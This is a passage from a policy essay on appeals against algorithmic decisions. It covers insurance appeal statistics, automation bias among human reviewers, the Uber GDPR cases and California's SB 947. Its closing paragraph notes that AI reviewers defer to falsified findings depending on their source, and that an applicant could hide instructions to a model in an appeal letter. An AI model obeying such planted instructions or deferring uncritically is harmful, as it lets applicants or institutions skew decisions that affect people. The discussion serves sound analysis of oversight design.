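People often want a human reviewer. The submissions that Lyons and colleagues analysed for the Australian government's AI principles also emphasised human review. A later online study, *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023), found that people who wanted more control over their lives had a stronger preference for human reviewers. The researchers theorise that people expect a human to be easier to influence. If so, the preference makes sense for each applicant but isn't evidence that human reviewers make fewer mistakes, because a reviewer who is easy to influence may also approve people who should have been rejected.

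### Whether a right to appeal makes decisions seem fairer

Some experiments have tested what affects people's opinion of an algorithmic decision. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023), 267 people read about Kim, whom a bank had refused a loan. Versions of the story differed in whether the bank explained the refusal, whether a human expert oversaw the system, whether Kim could contest the decision, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday. Participants rated how fair they found the information Kim received and the procedure the bank followed.

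Explanations improved ratings of the information and, with the other factors set aside, accounted for about 22% of the variation in them. A right to contest improved ratings of the procedure and accounted for about 14% of the variation in them by the same measure. Human oversight of the original decision had no detectable effect on ratings of the procedure. The results were about seven times as likely if oversight made no difference as if it made one, which is evidence against an effect.

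Participants seemed to value the right to contest just as much whether or not the bank had explained its decision. The results were about 13 times as likely if explanation and the right to contest did not interact as if they did. Ratings of the procedure also predicted how fair people found the whole process better than ratings of the information did. This is some of the most direct support for offering contestability without explanation, though it covers only people's opinions.

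But it doesn't show that people are content to go without an explanation. When asked what other information would have helped, 115 of the 133 participants who had read a version with no explanation said the bank should give one. The question was leading, though, and 51 of the 134 who had already seen an explanation asked for more.

The effect on procedural ratings is also less impressive than it looks. Those ratings averaged seven questions, one of which asked whether Kim could get the decision corrected. The right to contest had by far its largest effect on that question, as one would expect, since participants had just read that Kim could appeal. Even with an appeal, participants on average thought Kim had little chance to be heard and little influence over the result. On a scale from −3 to 3, their rating of Kim's chance to be heard rose from −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 or −0.65 with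 one, depending on the type of appeal. Their rating of Kim's influence rose from −1.69 to −1.21 or −1.30.

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports an experiment with several forms of appeal against decisions to remove social media content. Compared with having no appeal, none of them made users feel that the decision was fairer, that the system was more accountable or trustworthy, or that they had more control. In what they wrote, users disputed the decisions, but some also objected to the system's inconsistency, to automation, or to moderation as such, and an appeal about one post can't settle those larger complaints.

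The two experiments may disagree because Kim's story only mentioned a right to appeal, whereas the social media study looked at how people experienced appealing. People can easily approve of an appeal process they haven't been through. The experiments also concern different kinds of decision, and users may start out more cynical about Facebook than about banks.

People's perceptions of an appeal process are a poor measure of how well it protects them. Vaccaro (2020), in *Configuration and control in social media systems*, found that control settings on social media made users more satisfied whether or not the settings worked. An institution could presumably increase satisfaction in a similar way with an appeal form that nobody reads. Conversely, appeals may correct mistakes even if they don't affect perceptions. Perceptions matter mainly because people who expect to be ignored are less likely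 to appeal.

### How often patients and doctors appeal

The best counts come from American health insurance. Many people on Medicare, the public programme for older people and some disabled people, join private plans known as Medicare Advantage. Nearly all of these plans require prior authorisation for some care, so the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. Doctors and hospitals usually send the request. If the insurer refuses it, the patient or the provider can appeal.

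KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) analyses figures that these insurers must report to the government. In 2024 they decided 52.8 million requests and fully or partly refused 4.1 million (7.7%). Patients and providers appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and about 3.6 million were not appealed. The insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed.

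Insurers use AI to review some requests, but the figures don't identify which ones, so we can't tell from them how often AI was wrong or how people respond to an AI refusal. The figures also don't separate appeals by patients from appeals by providers. A hospital has staff who know the procedure and a financial reason to appeal, whereas Aisha, refused a mortgage, has nobody who will be paid if she wins. The 11.5% appeal rate could therefore overestimate how often people appeal when they must act alone, and it is already far below the rate for American disability benefits.

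The rates also vary widely between insurers and types of care. In Medicare Advantage, the share of refusals that were appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser, which mostly runs its own hospitals, to 19.9% at CVS. The share of appeals that succeeded ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. KFF also has 2022 appeal figures for the few services that need prior authorisation in traditional Medicare, which the government runs.

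| Programme and service | Appeal rate | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all services (2024) | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Traditional Medicare, all three services below (2022) | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| Non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% |
| Some hospital outpatient care | 6.6% | 22.2% |
| Some medical equipment | 1.5% | 63.9% |

In traditional Medicare, appeals about equipment were the rarest and succeeded most often. Perhaps only people with very strong cases appealed, or many others would have won but didn't try. We can't tell which from the appeal and success rates alone.

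KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 large insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage. The rate was 47% in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in the federally run part of the Affordable Care Act Marketplace, where people buy their own insurance.

The Medicare Advantage figures of 80.7% for 2024 and 67% for 2025 come from different sources, so the drop is not a trend. The 2024 figure comes from data that all insurers in the program sent to the government. The 2025 figure comes from numbers that six large insurers, with 69% of enrolment, posted on their own websites, and it covers only non-urgent requests. Those insurers only had to post percentages, and nobody can calculate an appeal rate from percentages alone. An insurer that reports a 0% success rate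 may have rejected every appeal or received none.

### How many wrong refusals get corrected

An overturn rate of 80.7% sounds reassuring to anyone thinking of appealing and alarming to anyone wondering about the other 3.6 million refusals. How alarming depends on how many of those were wrong. Let a be the appeal rate, v the overturn rate, and r the share of unappealed refusals that were wrong. If every reversal corrects an error and every refusal that survives an appeal was right, then

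share of errors corrected = av / (av + (1 − a)r).

Out of 1,000 refusals in 2024, people appealed 115, and insurers reversed about 93. The other 885 were not appealed. If 10% of these were wrong, 89 errors went uncorrected, so appeals corrected 93 out of 182, or 51%. If 40% were wrong, 354 errors went uncorrected, and appeals corrected only 21%. If unappealed refusals were wrong as often as appealed ones, the share corrected would equal the appeal rate, 11.5%.

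Nobody knows r. In Shavell's model it would be close to zero, because people know whether they were wronged and everyone with a good case appeals. KFF's figures suggest that it is higher. The appeal rate rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, yet insurers reversed more than 80% of appealed refusals in every year. If people with the best cases had already been appealing in 2019, the extra appeals should have been weaker and brought the overturn rate down. The rate stayed high, which suggests that many good cases went unappealed in 2019, and perhaps many still do. But this is only weak evidence, because enrolment grew by half over the same period and the refusals may have changed.

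The 51% figure assumes that the refusals upheld on appeal were right. Even if all 22 were wrong, it would fall only to about 46%.

The assumption about reversals matters more. KFF points out that an insurer may have refused a request because a document was missing and then approved it once the document arrived. If half of the reversals were of this kind and we don't count them as errors, then appeals corrected 34% of errors when r is 10% and 12% when r is 40%.

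Whether to count reversals caused by missing documents depends on whose error is being measured. The insurer may have decided correctly on the file it had, in which case reversals overstate how bad its reviewers or software are. But the patient needed the treatment, so for her the appeal corrected a wrong refusal. Either definition works as long as r uses the same one. If refusals caused by missing documents count as errors among appealed cases, they must also count among unappealed ones, such as when a doctor's office forgot to send an X-ray and the patient assumed the treatment wasn't covered.

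### Why people don't appeal

KFF's figures show how many refusals people appealed but not who gave up or why, because insurers report totals without any information about the patients. Evidence about the reasons has to come from smaller studies, many of them about social media, where the stakes are usually lower.

Some people don't understand what has happened. In earlier research that KFF cites, a quarter of insured adults had difficulty with specific terms their insurer used. The problem can arise even when a notice is short. *AppealMod* (Atreja et al., 2023) tested a form for users whom volunteer moderators had banned from a Reddit community. Of the 34 users who cared enough to complete it, 11 said they didn't know why they had been banned, although the ban message had included a reason.

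Some people can't find the process or see whether it is working. *I thought it was my mistake, but it's really the design* (2025) examined how accessible the tools for reporting and blocking content are on Facebook and X. Facebook had a page where users could follow their reports, but it was hard to find. The company's instructions often pointed to the wrong place, and a search found the page only if the user typed its exact name. X had no obvious way to follow a report. Users who couldn't see a result grew frustrated, lost confidence in themselves, and sometimes sent the same report again. The study is about reports, but an appeal with no visible progress would probably have the same effect. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2020), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, cite earlier research in which social media users complained of no clear instructions for appealing, no reply, and no access to a human.

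People also weigh the trouble of contesting a decision against the stakes. The property owners in the Amsterdam study said their willingness to pay for legal advice depended on its cost and the size of the penalty. Confusion and fear add to the trouble, especially for people who have little education, speak the language badly or have had bad experiences with officials. Some of the foreign property owners would have had such difficulties even though they were well educated.

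Finally, some people think they deserved the result. When a system gives no usable reasons, a person who trusts it may accept the decision. Some participants in the Amsterdam study assumed a public body would have used good data and made sound choices. An opaque system could therefore have a low appeal rate because it makes few mistakes or because people assume it does.

### What might lead more people to appeal

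Clearer notices are the easiest remedy to implement. A notice could begin with the decision, the rule and the fact that decided the case, and then give the deadline and one way to respond. When Atreja and colleagues found that people had missed the reason for their ban, they made a small change to the appeal form so that it began by asking users to copy and paste the reason from the ban message. This makes people look at the reason only once they have opened the form, so it probably improves the quality of appeals more than it increases their number.

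The interviews suggest that most people want a short account of their own case first and details about the system only if they ask. One participant in the Amsterdam study wanted a diagram of the case, with everything else at the end. The study of Facebook and X recommends a single page for tracking an appeal that shows the date of each step, the result, the reasons for it and how to appeal further.

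Helpers could do more than notices, because they can also tell a person that the refusal looks wrong. A counsellor who sees fifty refusals from the same system can notice patterns that none of the fifty people could see. *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop* (Schmude, Pahr and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface, designed with social counsellors, that helps them understand and challenge a welfare fraud detection system. Counsellors seem a better audience for technical explanations than the public. Most of the property owners couldn't use details of a model, but several would have gladly handed them to an expert. The health insurance figures are consistent with this, since providers are in effect professional helpers, but the figures don't show how many of the appeals would have happened without providers.

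A more drastic option is to stop relying on people to appeal. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a refusal on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Patients in Medicaid managed care and the ACA Marketplace have no such automatic review. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers consider first appeals more carefully. KFF notes that this may help explain why they reverse more refusals.

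Differences between insurers suggest this explanation is incomplete. UnitedHealth reversed 81% of appealed refusals in Medicaid managed care, which has no automatic outside review, while Kaiser reversed only 40% in Medicare Advantage, which has it. The programmes also cover different patients and treatments. Still, automatic referral certainly spares patients who lose the first appeal the effort of filing a second.

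An appeals process does nothing for the 88.5% of Medicare Advantage refusals that nobody appeals. Insurers could send every refusal for a second review, but they would have to review almost nine times as many cases as they do now. It would be more practical to do this only where a mistake could cause serious harm, or where the person is unlikely to be able to appeal, such as a patient who has just had a stroke.

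Online platforms in the European Union have a duty that falls between these options. Under the Digital Services Act, all but the smallest must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision to remove content or suspend an account. They must tell users about this right when they give reasons for the decision, and they can't use automation alone to decide complaints. They must also publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. Readers can see from these reports how much people use the process but, as with the insurers' figures, can't tell whether the unchallenged decisions were right.

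### Making appeals harder on purpose

Institutions that receive too many appeals have an interest in discouraging the bad ones. Atreja and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on this in r/pics, a Reddit photo-sharing community with more than 29 million members. The moderators complained that a banned user could send a one-line appeal in seconds, but the moderators then had to look through the user's history and ask questions. They also received a lot of abuse.

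Over four months in 2022, 880 banned users appealed. The researchers assigned 438 to the usual process, in which moderators saw every appeal. The other 442 received an automatic reply with a link to a form, and moderators saw an appeal only if the user completed the form. The form asked users to describe the rule that had led to the ban, explain their behaviour, say what they would do differently and judge which of five comments the community should allow. Half of those who completed it took less than five minutes.

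Only 131 of the 442 completed the form. Moderators saw 5 abusive appeals from this group and 58 from the other. They replied to 80% of the appeals they saw from this group, compared with 60% from the other, and granted roughly the same number in both. Shavell's model predicts this pattern when a small burden discourages people with weak cases but not the others.

The experiment also shows that an overturn rate reveals little by itself. Moderators granted 90 appeals. If these were split evenly between the two groups, moderators granted about 10% of the appeals they saw in the first group and about 34% in the second, even though they reinstated the same number of people in each. Part of the 80.7% overturn rate in Medicare Advantage could likewise reflect how hard it is to appeal.

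However, r/pics moderators often granted appeals out of forgiveness. They said they were more likely to reinstate users who apologised, and less likely to reinstate those who did not accept their mistake. A user who had done nothing wrong would have had trouble with a form that asked which rule they broke and how they would behave in future, so the equal totals don't show that the form was harmless to people banned by mistake. An agency that copied the idea should ask "What did we get wrong?" and let people answer by phone or with help. Users of r/pics are presumably comfortable online, but even five minutes of writing may be too much for someone who can't write well in the agency's language.

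### Appeals written by AI

A language model can now write such an appeal in seconds. Several American services, including Fight Health Insurance, Counterforce Health and Claimable, use AI to draft appeals for patients whose insurers have refused to pay. The patient supplies the refusal letter and some medical details, and the software writes an argument based on the insurer's policy and medical research. Anyone with a general chatbot can do something similar.

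The software can address several of these barriers by translating the notice into plain language, identifying the missing document, and writing in the style that reviewers expect. It can't reveal what is in a file that neither it nor the patient can access, and it may invent a study or misquote a policy, errors the patient would have trouble spotting. A service's own success rate would mean little without a comparison group, because Medicare Advantage insurers already overturn four out of five denials that are appealed.

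In Shavell's terms, AI lowers the cost of an appeal, and the effect depends on how high the cost was before. In the earlier example of 1,000 refusals, 200 of them wrong, nobody appeals when it costs $1,300. If AI lowers the cost to $600, only the 200 wronged people appeal. But if the cost falls from $300 to $150, the wronged people were already appealing and the other 800 now join them, so the tribunal hears five times as many appeals and corrects no additional mistakes.

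American health insurance looks closer to the first case, since few people appeal and most who do win. Credit reporting looks closer to the second, since many complaints come from companies that charge people to dispute accurate information. Insurers should therefore check how many AI-written appeals succeed before treating a rise in them as spam. If the overturn rate stays near 80% as appeals increase, the new appeals are about as good as the old ones.

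AI also weakens the filter that worked in r/pics. Atreja and colleagues chose open questions because regret is harder to fake in a text box than by ticking an option, but they ran their experiment a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A banned user could now paste the questions into a chatbot and get back a thoughtful apology, so the effort of writing no longer separates sincere people from the rest. Fluent writing is also no longer a sign that the person understands the rules or has a good case.

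Asking for longer or more personal statements would mostly burden people who write their own. Reviewers would do better to give less weight to how an appeal is written and more to the evidence submitted with it, such as a scan, a payslip, a licence or the drafts of an essay. People can forge documents with AI too, but an agency can often check a document with its issuer, which it can't do with an apology.

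## Do human reviewers correct the machine?

Suppose Aisha appeals and an underwriter opens her file. The score, 0.73, is at the top of his screen with the word "refuse" beside it. He could read her application and bank statements and make up his own mind, or he could skim them for a reason to agree with the score.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Research cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that people act on a machine's wrong advice and overlook problems it fails to flag. For someone appealing a refusal, the main danger is that the reviewer will accept wrong advice.

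### How often people accept a wrong output

Estimates of how often human reviewers correct the machine vary widely. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with an AI's suggested ratings in view. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

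Other experiments found much less automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the AI in moving their estimate across a 25% threshold. These changes corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38, which the paper reports as an automation bias rate of about 7%. But the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right, so this rate understates how often the experts were misled when the AI was wrong. Time pressure didn't make these mistakes more common, but it seemed to make them larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which also had people answer before they saw the AI's advice, found rates below 10% both at the US Military Academy and among the general public.

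Some of the variation probably comes from who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and had a reason to finish quickly. Studies of professionals doing something close to their usual work found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. The effort of correcting also matters. In an experiment cited in the Safety Report, 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI's errors when each correction took extra work.

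*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), one of the best field studies, is fairly encouraging. It examined a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff see a risk score when they decide whether to investigate a call. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could also check the score against the caller's account and the family's records. The European officers who rejected at least five out of six automated matches of air passengers similarly had other information to check the matches against.

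People can also gradually start to ignore a tool. Judges in Kentucky at first adjusted their decisions to a new risk score and then returned to their old habits, according to research cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

### Whether reviewers notice discrimination

A reviewer may be able to spot a wrong debt figure but not a bias spread thinly over many decisions. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the last group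 that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Automation bias alone probably doesn't explain this, because EU Policy Lab (2024), the European Commission's own account of the project, says that the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. They had preferences of their own. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. The researchers also paid the overseers according to how well the applicants they chose performed, which gave them a reason to use any feature that seemed to predict performance. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

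The AI's influence can be much stronger. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people selected applicants of different races at equal rates when they worked alone, but when they worked with a biased AI, they chose the group it favoured up to 90% of the time. An underwriter reviewing a single refusal would have little chance of noticing such a pattern in the AI's decisions or his own.

### Explanations for the reviewer

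The evidence that explanations help reviewers notice the machine's mistakes is poor. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

Even faithful explanations can make people worse at catching a model's mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple linear model. Some participants could see exactly how the model weighted each feature, so their explanation was faithful. They were worse at spotting the model's large mistakes than participants who saw only its output, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

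Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose hospital patients from descriptions. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the researchers added images showing which parts of an X-ray the model had relied on, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower, and the improvement could have been due to chance. Gaudeul and colleagues also showed their participants LIME explanations, and the discrimination persisted.

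Explanations aimed at a particular kind of error may do better. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that improvement from an experiment on parole. But a reviewer with Aisha's bank statements seems better equipped to correct her refusal than one with only an account of how the model reached 0.73.

### Green's argument

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks relying on reviewers can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. They typically let an agency use a questionable algorithm on condition that a person oversees it. Green argues that, since the evidence suggests people can't do this reliably, the condition makes a faulty tool look acceptable without fixing it. He also argues that it shifts blame from the agency and the vendor to the employee who signed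 the decision.

SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) recounts that Ben Wagner used the term "quasi-automation" for cases where people rubber-stamp a machine's decisions. It also recounts that Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the damage in a crash.

Green's conclusion is right about many reviewers who see only what the machine saw, but too pessimistic about appeals. In most of the experiments, people receive a machine's advice while making a first decision. On appeal, the reviewer also has an objection from the person affected, and often new documents. The Allegheny staff show that people can catch errors when they have independent information.

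Green's remedy is convincing either way. Before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm is suitable and that its form of oversight works. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that when people disagree about the correct outcome, it is hard to establish that a machine unduly influenced a reviewer. But an agency could measure the influence without knowing the correct outcome, by giving two groups of reviewers copies of the same closed files that differ only in the score. If 60% of the first group approve an application marked 0.85 and 35% of the second group approve the same application marked 0.73, the score has a large effect on the decision.

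### A fresh decision or a signature

In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment claims over two months, after software found that the treatment didn't match the diagnosis. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, which is too short to read a patient's file, so they were signing refusals without reviewing them. Cigna said the system sped up payment for routine tests.

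A reviewer needs several things to make a fresh decision:

- Authority to reverse the result, without having to prove a malfunction first. A checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) asks whether overseers can change outputs outside predefined exceptional cases.
- Enough time to read the file, and a workload that allows it.
- Evidence beyond the score and the data that produced it.
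- Independence from the first decision, so that reversing it doesn't embarrass the reviewer or the reviewer's boss.
- A record of what the reviewer considered and why it led to the result, so that somebody else can check.

Reviewers can use evidence only if they have time to examine it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes hiring software that transcribes recorded interviews and rates each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. A reviewer can check in a few seconds that someone rated 41% falls below the cut-off. To find out whether 41% is fair, she has to watch the interview, which could take half an hour. An employer that expects twenty reviews an hour leaves her time only for the first check.

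### Uber's drivers

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 after complaints from 171 French drivers. According to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary published by the European Data Protection Board, Uber's software automatically deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The drivers lost their income from Uber while locked out. The authority held that the deactivations violated the GDPR's prohibition of fully automated decisions, and that Uber had not informed drivers properly.

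In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French authority CNIL refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". It says the deactivations for suspected fraud were temporary, while those for low ratings could be temporary or permanent. Uber disputes this and told reporters that the suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation (The Next Web, *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*). Uber has appealed against the fine, and no court has given a final ruling.

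Uber says its policies now include human review and let drivers contest a suspension, according to *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026). This could be a real improvement, or the reviewers could just be signing off on the machine's decisions. An earlier case shows how a court can tell the difference.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a group of cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated several drivers for alleged fraud, and argued that employees in Kraków had reviewed their cases. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court found that the human involvement had been little more than symbolic. The drivers had no chance to give their side before losing their accounts.

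The court looked at what Uber's staff had contributed, and it expected Uber to show this. If any human involvement were enough, a company could escape the GDPR's prohibition by hiring somebody to click "confirm". It seems right to expect the evidence from Uber, since a driver can't know what its staff did in an office in Kraków.

### California's rule on corroboration

California has tried to put such a standard into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate its output. CDF Labor Law (2026), a law firm that represents employers, explains that the reviewer can use the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as personnel files and witness interviews.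 An employer may not use an output that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

The weak point is that reviewers are allowed to use the data behind the output. Suppose a warehouse tracks how long each worker's scanner sits idle, as Amazon has done, and its software recommends firing a woman for 95 idle minutes. A manager opens the scanner log, sees 95 minutes, and confirms the recommendation. But the log doesn't show that she spent those minutes helping an injured colleague. He would learn that only by asking her or a witness.

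An earlier version of the bill would have made the manager look further, because it required employers to order an "independent investigation", according to a California Legislature analysis. The final wording might still cover this case, since an output that leaves out the accident is arguably incomplete or misleading, but a manager who never talks to anyone has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

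After the decision, the employer must notify the worker in writing, and she can ask for a description of the data about her that the system primarily used. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that legislators removed workers' right to sue and left enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. They also replaced "worker" with "employee" and dropped deactivations from the bill's coverage, so the act probably doesn't help app drivers whom the law treats as contractors, the group that brought the European cases.

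### What the operator must have kept

An organisation can't find some errors later unless it saved the right records at the time. Suppose the bank reviews Aisha's appeal after three months. By then it has retrained its model, lowered its threshold to 0.78 and updated her credit history. It runs her application again and gets 0.79, so she would now be approved. This doesn't show whether the original refusal was wrong, because the model, the threshold and her credit history have all changed.

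If the bank kept her original inputs, the version of the model, the score and the lending policy then in force, including the threshold, the reviewer can separate the possibilities:

- Running the old inputs through the old model should give 0.73 again. If it doesn't, the software malfunctioned or the record is incomplete.
- Running corrected inputs through the old model shows whether a data error changed the result.
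- Comparing the score with the old policy shows whether the bank applied the right threshold to this type of loan.

Nobody has to understand the model to do any of this, but the bank does have to keep old versions in working order. That is harder with a language model, because the same model can give different answers to the same text and a vendor may withdraw a version. The bank should therefore save the full instructions, any documents the model used, its settings and the answer it gave. If the model is no longer available, the bank can't test the effect of a correction, and the fair response is to decide the case again from scratch.

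Keeping complete records creates a privacy risk, since they contain people's financial details or medical histories. A sensible compromise would be to keep them until the appeal deadline, and longer if someone appeals.

The reviewer's work also needs a record. Software can easily log which documents a reviewer opened and for how long. The log can prove that nobody looked at the evidence, though not that a reviewer who opened it thought about it.

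### When the reviewer should see the output

An organisation can show reviewers the machine's output at the start, show it after they have reached a provisional decision, or never show it.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) compared the first two options with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Deciding first therefore didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, including one that had them decide first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked them less.

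Automation bias was less common in the tumour-cell experiment than in the mammogram one, which also fits the idea that deciding first helps. This evidence is only suggestive, because the tasks and the ways of counting differed so much.

Suppose people appeal 1,000 refusals, 200 of which were wrong. A reviewer who never sees the machine's output and judges 80% of cases correctly would correct 160 of the wrong refusals and mistakenly reverse 160 of the 800 right ones. A second reviewer has the same ability but sees the output first and simply accepts it in 60% of cases. He would correct only 64 wrong refusals and mistakenly reverse 64 right ones.

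| | Never sees the output | Accepts the output in 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals corrected | 160 of 200 | 64 of 200 |
| Right refusals reversed | 160 of 800 | 64 of 800 |
| Total mistakes | 200 | 200 |

Both reviewers make 200 mistakes, so an organisation that measured only accuracy would rate them equally. But the second leaves 136 people wrongly refused, compared with 40 for the first. If the purpose of an appeal is to correct wrong refusals, the machine's output should stay hidden at least until the reviewer has written down a provisional decision. If the organisation then reveals the output, it should ask the reviewer to give a reason for any change to that decision. Where a mistaken approval is very dangerous, as with a licence to fly, the second reviewer might be preferable.

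A reviewer who handles only appeals knows that each application was refused, even if the score is hidden. The organisation could mix in some approved applications so that the reviewer can't infer the result. This would take extra time, but it would also show how often reviewers refuse people whom the system accepted.

### Who benefits when a refusal stands

A reviewer can have all the right evidence and still have an incentive to uphold the refusal. An underwriter who approves Aisha may have to answer for it if she defaults, but if he wrongly confirms the refusal, nobody will find out that she would have repaid.

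The organisation can also have a financial incentive to uphold a refusal. Medicare Advantage insurers receive a fixed amount per patient, so they save money when they refuse a treatment. But a refusal they uphold on appeal goes automatically to an outside reviewer, and this may make them more careful. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans* (2023) calls this a "sentinel effect".

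Suppose a treatment costs an insurer $2,000, defending a refusal before the outside reviewer costs $500, and the reviewer reverses 80% of wrong refusals. If every upheld refusal goes to the outside reviewer, upholding a wrong one costs the insurer an average of 500 + 0.80 × 2,000 = $2,100, so it would save money by approving the treatment at once. If patients have to request the outside review and only 5% do, upholding a wrong refusal costs an average of 0.05 × 2,100 = $105.

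The figures from 2019 fit this reasoning. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 82% of appealed refusals themselves, compared with 36% in Medicaid managed care, where no referral is automatic. The outside reviewer then reversed only 9% of the Medicare Advantage refusals it received, or one or two per 100 appeals. Fourteen of the 37 states the inspector general examined offered outside medical review in Medicaid, but patients there used it for only 5% of upheld refusals. The reviewers reversed 46% of these, which is also one or two per 100 appeals. Outside reviewers thus directly reversed about as many refusals per appeal in both programmes, and nearly all of the difference came from the insurers' own decisions.

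The comparison doesn't prove that automatic referral was the cause. The government also audits a sample of Medicare Advantage refusals each year and collects data on all of them, while many states did neither for Medicaid. The 9% could also mean that the outside reviewer is too deferential.

The incentive is weaker for the first decision, because the insurer keeps the savings if nobody appeals. In an earlier study, the inspector general's physicians found that 13% of the treatments Medicare Advantage insurers refused met Medicare's coverage rules.

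The same incentive should work for decisions made by AI, because it depends on the consequences of a mistake for the organisation, not on whether a person or an AI made it. A bank would probably review refusals more carefully if every refusal it upheld went automatically to an ombudsman.

### AI as the reviewer

Organisations will be tempted to let a second AI system hear appeals. It could read a 300-page medical file in full, which a hurried doctor won't, and concern about embarrassing a colleague wouldn't affect its decision. Several of the laws described earlier require a human reviewer, and Colorado's draft rules would ban even automated assistance. The idea still deserves consideration, especially where a doctor would otherwise spend only 1.2 seconds on the case.

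How well a second system can review the first depends largely on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each is wrong about 100 of 1,000 applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second system will repeat about 10 of the first one's mistakes and catch the other 90. If they share 60 mistakes, it will catch only 40. Its accuracy is 90% in both cases, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well it would work as a reviewer.

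Language models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Buying a second model from another vendor therefore doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent of the first model's.

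Even an identical model can correct some refusals. If the bank had Aisha's debts wrong, rerunning the same model with the right figure may be enough. A language model could also consider a signed job contract that the original scoring model had no field for. But a model with the same errors as the first can't detect that the first misjudged someone whose data were correct and complete.

AI reviewers may also be too easy to sway. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* gave an AI agent a false finding about a medical image and had it defend or revise its own reading. Whether the agent revised its reading depended on the finding's supposed source. A reviewer with this weakness might defer to the bank's score because it came from the bank. An applicant could exploit the same weakness by hiding instructions to the model in her letter.

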